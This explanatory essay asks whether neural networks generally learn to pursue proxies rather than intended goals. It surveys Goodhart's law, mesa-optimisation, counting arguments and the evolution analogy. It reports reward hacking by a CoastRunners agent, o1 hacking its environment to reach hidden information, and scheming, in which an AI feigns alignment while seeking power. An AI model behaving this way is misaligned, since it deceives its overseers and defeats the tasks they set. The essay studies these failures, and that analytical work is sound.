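# Do neural networks learn to pursue proxies instead of what was intended? The evidence for and against a general law

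## What the claim says and what would make it a law

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend. Many people in the field hold that a neural network trained by present methods ends up pursuing a proxy for its designers' goal, one that matched the goal well enough during training but diverges from it later. Some writers treat this as a law that will hold for any sufficiently capable network. Others see a set of accidents, each with its own cause and often its own fix. The dispute is hard to settle partly because it involves several different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

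### How training works, and where the proxy comes in

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that it does better next time. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would improve a score, changes the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times with fresh examples. The score comes from the *training signal*, which is the loss, reward or rating that training uses to change the weights. If two networks would earn the same score, the training signal does not steer the algorithm towards the one the designers would prefer.

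Language models learn from several training signals in turn. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text. Developers may then train it on chosen examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives reward for the good ones. Sometimes people supply the judgements, often through a *reward model*, a second network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a test suite or another model.

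None of these scores is exactly what the developers want. The *intended goal* is everything designers or users want the system to do, and usually nobody can write all of it down. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of asking for coffee. A friend infers the unstated details from shared culture and the situation. An AI agent might buy a coffee plantation or order a cup for delivery in three weeks, either of which would count as getting coffee. Developers therefore train on a *proxy*, a stand-in that agrees with the intended goal in some situations but not others. For example, they use a rater's approval as a proxy for helpfulness and a passed test suite as a proxy for working code.

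OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

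The training process worked, but the training signal did not match the intended goal, a problem that alignment researchers call *outer misalignment*. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps toward the real objective, and notes that it changed which strategy was best. Under that scoring, the best strategy was to go in circles. The agent's behavior is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

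Suppose instead that the designers had rewarded the boat only for winning, but had trained it only on courses where a line of green targets led to the finish. Winning the race and following the green targets would have earned identical rewards. On a new course where the targets lead into a lagoon, the boat may follow them there with great skill. The reward was correct, but the trained network pursues something else. This gap between the training signal and what the network pursues is called *inner misalignment*. The boat's failure is a type of inner misalignment called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a network competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the wrong and right goals coincided. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, since goal misgeneralisation can occur even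 when the specification is correct.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) does not separate these failures. It treats misspecification, specification gaming, reward hacking and "goodharting", among others, as one underlying failure with technical differences. That is good enough for a general warning but a poor way to handle evidence, because the remedies differ. A better score would have fixed OpenAI's boat but would do nothing for the imaginary one, which needed more varied courses.

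### Goodhart's law

Writers who think the boat is an instance of something general usually cite Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it as a means of control. The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Strathern's version is catchier and much stronger, because it drops "tend to" and covers any measure at all, while Goodhart was writing about regularities that a government uses to steer something. Neither version specifies how quickly or how badly a measure deteriorates.

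Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, complain that people have stretched the phrase until its meaning is unclear. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and they separate four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it.
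- *Extremal*: selection pushes into unusual territory, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the link to the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

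Only the first of these mechanisms is guaranteed to occur. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". In their model, the measured score is M = G + noise, where G is the true value. A very high M probably reflects both a high G and lucky noise, so G will on average fall short of what M suggests. If G and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an option that scores four points above average is on average two points above average in true value. That is still two points better than a random pick, and an option that scores six will on average be better again. Under these assumptions, selecting harder on the proxy improves the true value by less than the score suggests, but never lowers it on average. Harm requires one of the other three mechanisms or noise with a less well-behaved distribution, and whether any of those is present depends on the case. It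 is defensible to say both that Goodhart's law is unavoidable and that it is dangerous, but the simplest argument for the first claim does not support the second.

OpenAI's boat looks mainly extremal. In ordinary play, a high score and a good race presumably go together, which is why the company trusted the score. Reinforcement learning then searched far outside ordinary play. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores on the proxy, and *overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the process serves the intended goal less well. For example, an agent might get better at both racing and scoring as it learns to steer round the course and pick up targets, then reach overoptimisation when it discovers the lagoon, where it gains points but loses the race.

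### Five claims in one

"Neural networks learn to pursue proxies" breaks down into five statements.

1. The training signal differs from the intended goal.
2. The trained network has a *learned objective*, that is, a goal represented in it that steers its behaviour.
3. That objective differs from the intended goal.
4. The difference is substantial, and it grows with optimisation pressure.
5. All of this holds across architectures, tasks and training methods.

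The boat example establishes the first for one game. It provides little evidence about the second, because a recording of a boat going in circles can't show whether the network contains anything like the aim "hit targets" or only a set of steering habits that happened to earn reward.

The third statement does not follow from the first. A network might learn the intended goal from a signal that captures it imperfectly, if that goal accounts for most of the rewards and is easy to learn. It might also fail to learn the intended goal when the signal is perfect, as in the altered race. So even a long list of flawed reward functions does not settle whether the third statement is true.

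Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because a difference of *some* size is almost certain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions of misalignment and finds that they share a core of goals or behaviours that are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective. It adds that some degree of misalignment in artificial agents would not be surprising on that definition. The misalignment need not be serious either. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), agents that exploit flaws in a reward function have typically produced "benign but unintended behavior". It is therefore easy to show that a network's goal differs from the intended one, and the argument has to be about how large the difference is and whether it grows.

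"Grows with optimisation pressure" is also ambiguous. For a network, it could refer to more training against the same proxy or to more power for a system whose training is over. Nate Soares, a researcher who argues that the general claim is true, explained the growth on the podcast Clearer Thinking using the example of human appetite. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but once people could make Oreos and Doritos, a small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them became a large one. That gap grew because people had new options, not because natural selection had become stronger. Evidence about one kind of growth may not apply to the other, and the boat, which had the same controls throughout, is evidence only about the effect of more training.

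The fifth statement generalises from a finding, so no single experiment can establish it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a pathway to AI catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same applies to these five statements. Someone who gives each statement an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

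### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

One common objection is that a highly capable system would understand what people meant. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this argument in a public debate on AI risk, and *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her. She was responding to a scenario in which an AI given the task of fixing climate change decides to eliminate humans as the source of emissions. Mitchell argued that it is a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in all respects but lacks the common sense to see why they made the request.

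This objection works against some versions of the claim. An agent that buys a coffee plantation because it misread the request has a comprehension problem, and comprehension improves with capability. The claim about proxies concerns what an agent pursues, even when it understands the request. In May 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, added a note to an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting to readers who took it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky wrote that the essay's argument is about what one has to get a superintelligence to *want*.

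The boat illustrates the distinction. OpenAI's 2016 agent had learned to play one game for points, and there is no reason to think it had any notion of what a race is for. A current language model can explain what a race is for, but if developers trained it on CoastRunners points, it might still circle the lagoon, and explain when asked that this is not what racing is about. Understanding can even make the problem worse, because *reward-seeking*, which means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards, requires a good grasp of the grader. A model can seek reward in this way even if it understands perfectly what the designers would have preferred.

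Understanding is still relevant. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that a system can know what "honesty" or "helpfulness" means without being motivated by it. But language models acquire such concepts very early, in pre-training, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that the same concepts will shape their motives. That seems right, though comprehension is only some evidence about the third statement in the list, not proof.

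### How strong a claim, and what would make it a law

Each of the five statements comes in at least three strengths: it can happen, it usually happens, or it always happens under enough pressure.

One good example is enough to prove that something can happen. The CoastRunners boat showed in 2016 that a network trained on a flawed signal can learn to pursue a proxy, so that possibility is now hard to dispute.

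"Usually" is a claim about frequency, so it has to specify which training runs are being counted. A collection of failures can't show how many runs there were in total, because people rarely write about the successes. OpenAI's own post about the boat race says of imperfect proxies that "Often this works well", but retellings tend to omit that line. Carlsmith similarly complains that people treat released models' strange or bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. It would be consistent to draw no conclusions from either, but not to draw them only from the bad cases.

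"Always, under enough pressure" is a different kind of claim, because no well-behaved system counts against it; the pressure may have been too low. On a weaker reading, every proxy fails at some level of pressure, but that level may differ between proxies and, for some, may be higher than any system we could build would reach. The claim could then be true even if no real system ever went wrong. On a stronger reading, practically all proxies fail at a single level. Drawing a practical conclusion requires either the stronger reading or knowing where the levels lie.

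A law of proxies would need a scope, a predicted quantity, grounds for extending it to untested cases, and some observation that would count against it. Hooke's law has all four. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension, up to the elastic limit. The law covers springs and other elastic bodies below that limit, and it predicts how much force a given extension requires. People trust it for springs they have never tested because it has held for a great variety of them and because physics explains why it should. Hanging a weight on a spring and measuring the extension could show that the law is wrong. Strathern's sentence has unlimited scope and predicts no quantity, so it is best taken as a proverb, which can be useful but doesn't justify confidence about a system nobody has built yet.

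*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) comes nearer. It argues that limits on the network, the data and the optimisation "guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective", however well the developers specify it. This claim is very broad, but it guarantees only that the deviation is more than zero, which establishes the easy part of the fourth statement and not the part in dispute. The paper also argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. If so, a system that has not yet broken down is no evidence against the theory, and the theory doesn't meet the fourth requirement for the part that matters.

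Yudkowsky and Soares give the strongest general wording in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a sentence quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They assume the second statement and assert the third and fifth in nearly their strongest form. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, is just as general. It uses biology as one example of how a process that grows minds can miss its target, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect things to "get complex and go off the rails" in any such process, whether or not it has a parallel in biology.

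Judged by the standard of Hooke's law, the claim has a scope, which is mature AI of any origin, but it gives a probability without a figure. The book also calls the preferences practically impossible to predict, which may seem an odd basis for confidence. The review offers a reasonable defence: someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still predict that their own ticket will lose. This defence works if training resembles buying a ticket. But training selects among networks, and how narrowly it selects for what the designers wanted is the question in dispute. A mature AI with good preferences would refute the claim, but there is no such system to examine. Today's helpful models are weak evidence against the claim on this view, because Soares thinks their helpfulness probably will not carry over.

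Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the claim more carefully. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is that virtually any goal specification, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They put it forward as a hypothesis and stay agnostic about whether it is true. They examine the following argument. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, and an imperfect goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment, because almost anything in it can serve as a resource. Humans depend on that environment, so extreme disruption kills them, and restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will by default not hold. They call their version of the law weak because it covers only the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be out of reach in practice, so a sceptic about AI risk could accept it. They leave aside a quantitative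 version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause undesirable outcomes.

Kovarik and colleagues worry mainly about how to test the hypothesis. They argue that people should not test it by experiment unless they are already confident it is false, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. That leaves theoretical models. To be informative about the argument, a model would need, among other things, a world whose parts an agent can dismantle, an outcome that stands for human extinction, and notions such as "human" and "harm" that are not simply labels in the code. CoastRunners falls short because crashing the boat, even if one imagines that the captain dies, is not extinction in the sense they need. Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse, and they conclude that the dynamics might be "invisible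 to current scientific methods" whether or not the danger is real.

This obstacle to testing applies to claims about extinction and arbitrarily powerful optimisers, but more ordinary claims can be tested without risk to anybody. Researchers can train a small agent on an ambiguous goal and see which goal it follows, or plot a proxy score against a better measure as they increase optimisation pressure. Such experiments cannot by themselves meet the third requirement for a law, which is a reason to expect the same result in much more capable systems.

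## Arguments that divergence is the default

The boat going in circles shows that a network can learn a proxy. People who argue that networks usually do have mostly relied on general arguments about training: training leaves the goal ambiguous, unintended goals outnumber intended ones, evolution failed at a similar task, and some error always remains. Setting out each argument as a short list of premises makes the weak premise easier to find.

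### Many goals fit the same training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument from ambiguity its standard form. They consider networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside them. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*, which is one kind of learned objective. Doing a job well isn't enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Whether trained networks contain objectives in this sense is a separate dispute. Supposing that some do, the argument runs:

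1. Training selects a network by its outputs in the training situations, not by the objective behind them.
2. Many different objectives would lead to equally good outputs in those situations.
3. Some of those objectives lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
4. So a network that does well in training may have an unintended objective, and training gives no warning of it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so seeking doors and seeking red objects earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might go to either the door or a red object.

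Sometimes the ambiguity persists even though the data could resolve it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights. The delay before the reward suggests that it comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants the button pressed and an agent that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can, so a process that evaluates only their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

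Hubinger and colleagues call a network *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training signal on past data but not across the situations it may meet later. They illustrate three types with a cleaning robot. In *proxy alignment*, the robot values something connected with cleanliness. If it values the act of sweeping, it will leave the floor clean as a side effect until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. It might instead value having dust in its bag, and clean floors only until it finds that it can fill the bag with soil from a potted plant. In *approximate alignment*, the robot's objective is as close to the right one as its network can represent. In *suboptimality alignment*, the robot behaves well only because it is mistaken about something. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist will clean while it believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, and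 will stop once it learns that the dirt still exists.

Even if the whole argument is right, the gap could grow or shrink with capability, depending on which of these varieties occurs. A larger network should narrow the gap in approximate alignment, but a better understanding of the world triggers the failure in suboptimality alignment.

Ambiguity shows only that a wrong objective is possible. For it to be the default, training would have to favour proxies, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might. One is that proxies are faster to act on, because an agent that cared only about a distant goal would have to work out at every step what served it. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain has an immediate reason to avoid it. Another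 is that the proxy-seeking version may develop first. If good performance requires handling the proxies anyway, an agent pursuing the real goal must also understand how the proxies relate to it. They add that the proxy-seeking version might become better aligned later.

Developers can resolve ambiguities like the one about red by varying the training, in this case by adding some blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this could work in principle if, for every easier-to-learn objective, training includes a situation where that objective leads to the wrong action. But they warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended objective becomes more complex. If ease of learning depends only on length in bits, an objective of n bits has 2ⁿ − 1 shorter rivals.

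This is less of a problem than it sounds, because one situation can eliminate many rivals at once. A maze with a blue door counts against every goal that depends on redness. If each new situation eliminated half the surviving rivals, about n situations would be enough, rather than 2ⁿ.

The better reply to the objection is that some rival goals can't be ruled out by any available training situation. "Do what the user wants" and "do what the grader will approve of" lead to the same action wherever the grader is right. Where the grader is wrong, they lead to different actions, and training rewards the one the grader approves of. More varied situations help only if someone can spot and correct the grader's mistakes. Underdetermination is therefore a serious problem for goals that track the grader, but a much more manageable one for goals like "reach something red".

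### Most of the goals that fit are unintended

The counting argument tries to get from "may have an unintended objective" to "almost certainly does":

1. Training gives a capable AI one of the goals that are compatible with doing well in training.
2. The overwhelming majority of those goals are unintended.
3. We know of nothing that favours the intended ones strongly enough to make up for their rarity.
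4. So the AI will almost certainly have an unintended goal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version of the counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while planning to gain power for its own ends. Their main objection, which also applies to the general version, is that parallel reasoning leads to an obviously false conclusion. A network that generalises has to do something fairly specific on inputs it has never seen, while a network that only memorised its training examples can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore far more memorising networks, and by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one, but it usually produces networks that generalise.

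Their worked example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so roughly 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 training sums right. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the test sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the network learned to do sums outside its training set.

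Networks can generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training with the same architecture and data reached 98.5 percent, so gradient descent did not settle on the bad solutions even though they were close by.

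Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Defenders of counting answer that the addition example wrongly applies this rule to functions. Training searches over weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes, drawing on a reply by Hubinger, argues that counting and a preference for simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a simple specification leaves more of the network's weights free to take any value.

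As a toy example, suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1. Storing the training answers in a table fixes 50 of them, while implementing the general rule for addition fixes only 20. The remaining weights can take any value, so 2⁵⁰ settings contain the table and 2⁸⁰ implement the rule. About a billion times as many settings therefore implement the rule, even though it is a single function and networks containing the table can behave in an enormous variety of ways on new sums.

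Real networks do seem to behave somewhat like this. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment with a small network that took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from those inputs to that output, and the network could express almost all of them. But when its weights were chosen at random, the functions that came up with high probability were all simple, meaning that their tables of outputs could be compressed a lot.

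Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, came closer to an actual count. They took small image classifiers whose weights could each have only two values, and estimated how well the weight settings that fit all the training images classify new ones. With 600 handwritten digits to fit, a typical such setting classified 73 to 77 percent of new digits correctly, depending on the architecture, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Gradient-based training averaged 80 to 89 percent. With only 30 digits to fit, the typical setting managed about 30 percent and gradient-based training 46 to 60 percent. Counting weight settings, unlike counting functions, therefore predicts that these networks generalise, but training adds a bias that the count does not capture, especially when data are scarce. These networks had at most about 152,000 weights, which is tiny by current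 standards.

Belrose has since helped produce evidence on the same side. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the size of the region around a trained network within which its behaviour hardly changes. For an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, this region was smaller for a poisoned version than for the normal one. They call their results broadly consistent with the idea that networks generalise well mainly because well-behaved functions take up more of the space of weights.

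The repaired argument escapes the parody, but it now needs more than the observation that there are many unintended goals. One has to know how much of the space of weights they occupy together, compared with the intended goal. A preference for simplicity doesn't settle this, because, as *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out, such a preference leads to good generalisation only if the thing to be learned is simple in the same sense. Addition evidently is, but nobody has done the calculation for "be helpful" and "seem helpful", and it isn't clear how one would.

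Byrnes also makes an argument that doesn't need the calculation. A sufficiently capable AI that knew it was in training would give the right answers whatever its goals were, because failing would interfere with its plans. Every goal would then fit the training data, so the data couldn't narrow them down. The comparison with learning addition fails for such an AI, because a network with the wrong rule for addition gets sums wrong and training corrects it. But the argument assumes that the AI already has some unintended long-term goal, and the ability to scheme for it, before training has instilled a better one. Byrnes grants that simple game-playing networks are far from this and doubts that it describes current language models well. He agrees that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

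A more basic difficulty is that the share of goals that are friendly depends on how one divides up the possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the circumference, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere in the disc.

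One commenter responds that friendly goals will be rare under almost any division unless very specific information is built in to favour them. That is plausible, but training is meant to build in such information, and a feature's rarity among all possibilities is weak evidence of how often a given selection process will find it. The post illustrates this with animals: of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce a creature with legs, yet natural selection produces legs without much trouble.

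Defenders also reply that deep learning works as well as it does because developers spent years discarding architectures and methods that generalised badly. The success of today's methods at image recognition or addition therefore doesn't mean that a first attempt at instilling a new kind of goal will succeed. This seems right, and it limits how reassuring the failure of the original counting argument is. But it shows only that the track record may not carry over, which isn't enough to support "almost certainly".

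### Evolution as a precedent

If evolution is a fair comparison, there is at least one case in which a powerful selection process has already run, and we can look at the result:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on more of their genes.
2. It eventually produced humans, who are intelligent and pursue goals.
3. Few humans care about the frequency of their genes, and many act against it, for example by choosing not to have children.
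4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection, since it also keeps whatever scores well.
5. So gradient descent will probably produce capable AI that wants something other than what its training selected for.

The first three premises are well supported. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, even though Koreans had enough food and medicine. Soares's example of the taste for sugar and fat is similar.

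The fourth premise is the problematic one. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain their concepts, but say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it more. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they support their central thesis with this analogy instead of evidence.

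Critics argue that the analogy to evolution compares the wrong processes. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly. Evolution selects genomes, which specify how to grow a brain and some crude rewards, such as sweetness and pain, but not the connections in an adult's brain. The brain then learns from experience over a lifetime. On this view, training corresponds to a person's upbringing, and evolution corresponds to the designers' choice of architecture and reward. The relevant test is then whether people come to want the things their rewards reinforced, and to a fair extent they do.

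This is a good objection, but the precedent still isn't reassuring. People also acquire goals only loosely related to their built-in rewards, such as finishing a novel or being remembered after death. Many would refuse a drug that gave them constant pleasure and nothing else. If a lifetime of learning is the right comparison, it still suggests that a learner's goals can differ from the signal that shaped them, though it no longer suggests that they will end up with almost no connection to it.

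Another difference, which Hubinger and colleagues point out themselves, is that early humans had no sensory evidence that DNA existed, so they had no way of understanding a goal defined in terms of genes. To make them care about their genes, evolution would have had to encode an innate model of genetics in the genome, whereas hunger and pain relate directly to what the senses supply. A language model, by contrast, has read a vast amount about helpfulness and honesty before it is first rewarded for them, though understanding a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it.

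Belrose and Pope object to the way the question is posed. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked how natural selection could produce frogs that aim at flies in particular, when snapping at small black dots would have fed them equally well. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it shows why looking for a precise inner goal is a mistake. In their view, if a selection process produces creatures that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, those creatures are aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

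That seems fair for frogs in a pond, but humans did go on to encounter contraception and processed food, and evolution had not prepared them for either. People worry that "likely to encounter" may not cover the situations that matter when AI does new things in the world. The precedent does establish that strong selection can produce a capable agent whose aims differ from what it was selected for. But it is a single case, and the differences in method and information make it a poor guide to how often the same thing will happen in machine learning.

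### Error that training never removes

Some of the arguments so far depend on which goals training happens to favour. Maier and colleagues, whose guarantee of "systematic deviations" was mentioned earlier, try to do without that. They give a name, the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, to the common belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. Stated exactly, the assumption is that no possible function would achieve a lower loss than the trained model, averaged over all the situations the model will face in use. Their argument against it, and what they take to follow, is this:

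1. The assumption holds only if training leaves no error.
2. Every real network has limited size, learns from limited data and trains for a limited time, so some error always remains.
3. So every trained network deviates from its training objective, however well the developers specified it.
4. So the goal it pursues differs from the one they intended.

For the first three steps they use a standard result from learning theory. Write L(f) for the average loss of a function f over all the situations it will face in use. Then

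L(f_trained) − L(f_ideal) = [L(f_trained) − L(f_fit)] + [L(f_fit) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f_ideal)]

Here f_ideal is the best function of any kind, f_class is the best one that this network could represent, f_fit is the one that does best on the training data, and f_trained is the one that training produces. The left-hand side is the *excess risk*. The first bracket is the *optimisation error*, which comes from stopping short of the best fit. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning from a sample instead of the whole range of situations. The third is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of what the network can represent.

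Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be negative, but optimisation error can be. The function that fits the training data best may also have fitted accidental patterns in it, and stopping training early can then give a lower loss on new cases. Suppose the ideal function gets 2 percent of new cases wrong, the best function the network can represent gets 3 percent, the one that fits the training data best gets 8 percent, and a network stopped early gets 5 percent. The excess risk is 3 points, made up of 1 from approximation, 5 from estimation and −3 from optimisation. The mistake doesn't support the assumption or undermine the third step, because the total can't be negative and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel exactly.

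The crucial fourth step does not follow. Two agents could each fail in 3 percent of mazes, one at random and the other whenever there is something red to go to. Their excess risk would be identical, because the formula measures how much a network gets wrong, not why. Yet only the second agent has anything like a different goal. The argument therefore guarantees that a network will be imperfect, but not that it will have a different goal.

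Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *capability misgeneralisation*, in which a network acts incompetently in new situations. They describe an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those predicted results. If the predictions are poor, improving them makes the agent behave better. If the scoring is systematically biased, improving the predictions can make the behaviour worse, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong result. Progress in AI tends to reduce random error but can aggravate a wrong aim, so an argument that doesn't separate the two can't support a prediction of growing divergence.

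Maier and colleagues offer a partial link between learning errors and proxy aims. They concede that approximation and optimisation errors "leave the learning objective itself unchanged" and instead emphasise estimation error. A limited sample can contain accidental patterns, and a network trained on it may learn those too. They cite an image model that had learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and failed to recognise insects elsewhere. This bias is closer to an aim than random error is, because it is consistent, but an image classifier doesn't pursue leafy backgrounds. Evidence of a proxy aim would require a network that plans, and a reason to think that the accidental pattern had become part of what it plans for.

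At that point, the argument is the same as the one about red doors. Maier and colleagues support it by saying that vastly more predictors fit the sample than are ideal, but Belrose and Pope showed that counting functions in this way is a bad guide. To argue that the deviation is harmful, and not just that it exists, Maier and colleagues rely on theorems about how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. The decomposition itself proves that perfection is unattainable, but it gives no independent reason to expect a different goal.

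### Who has to prove what

None of these arguments involves an experiment on a goal-directed AI, and people disagree about how much weight they deserve without one. Ngo and colleagues defend reasoning about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised, which they call pre-formal conjectures. They admit that this calls for caution but give three reasons for doing it anyway. First, nobody can formally verify that a present-day network will behave as intended, so informal analysis is needed. Second, new abilities can emerge in networks with little warning. Third, the field moves fast, partly because AI is speeding up its own development, so clean evidence might come too late.

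These are three good reasons to think about the problem early, but not to believe any particular answer. They would apply just as much if networks turned out to generalise their goals perfectly well.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for neither laying out their premises clearly nor offering a theory that data could refute. This criticism applies less to Ngo and colleagues. Their conjectures deserve more credit than ones that fit any outcome, because they concern a specific recipe, pre-training followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and behaviour that people could look for. In 2022 they argued that models aware of their situation could use that awareness to exploit flaws in their training feedback. When they revised the paper in 2025, they added an example from OpenAI's o1, which had hacked its own virtual environment to get at hidden information.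 Because they chose the example afterwards, it is weaker support than a successful specific forecast would be. It also concerns reward hacking, not the harder question of which goals a network ultimately pursues.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two burdens of proof, one for action and one for belief. The burden for action applies even when failure is unlikely. An engineer has to show that a bridge will stand before people drive over it, although most bridges do. Similarly, someone who thinks serious divergence is fairly unlikely can still insist that developers produce evidence against it, given what is at stake. The burden for belief falls on both sides, because "networks usually end up with a substantially different goal" and "networks usually end up with roughly the intended goal" are both claims about how training works, and both need support.

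People have nonetheless taken extreme positions based on argument alone. Yudkowsky and Soares call good preferences in a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely". Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their claim is narrower, but they are equally confident. Rejecting the main arguments for scheming is a reason to stop expecting it, but justifying a probability as low as one in a thousand takes positive evidence about what training favours. They mention some only briefly, such as the bias of networks towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do.

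*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* prefers not to assign a probability in such deep ignorance. A commenter objects that everyone has some probability in mind, because anyone would accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligence turned out not to kill everyone and cost one cent if it did. The same commenter defends counting but concedes most of what its critics want, saying that "almost all the work" lies in figuring out how the details of training change the initial odds.

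Before any experiment, it is reasonable to be nearly certain that a trained network's goal will differ in some way from the intended one, and confident that a network can acquire a proxy as its goal. A probability anywhere from about one in five to four in five seems defensible for the claim that networks usually acquire a substantially different goal. Training does leave the goal ambiguous, especially when the alternatives are goals that track the grader. But the simplest counting argument fails on ordinary learning tasks, and evolution is a single case that differs from network training in important ways.

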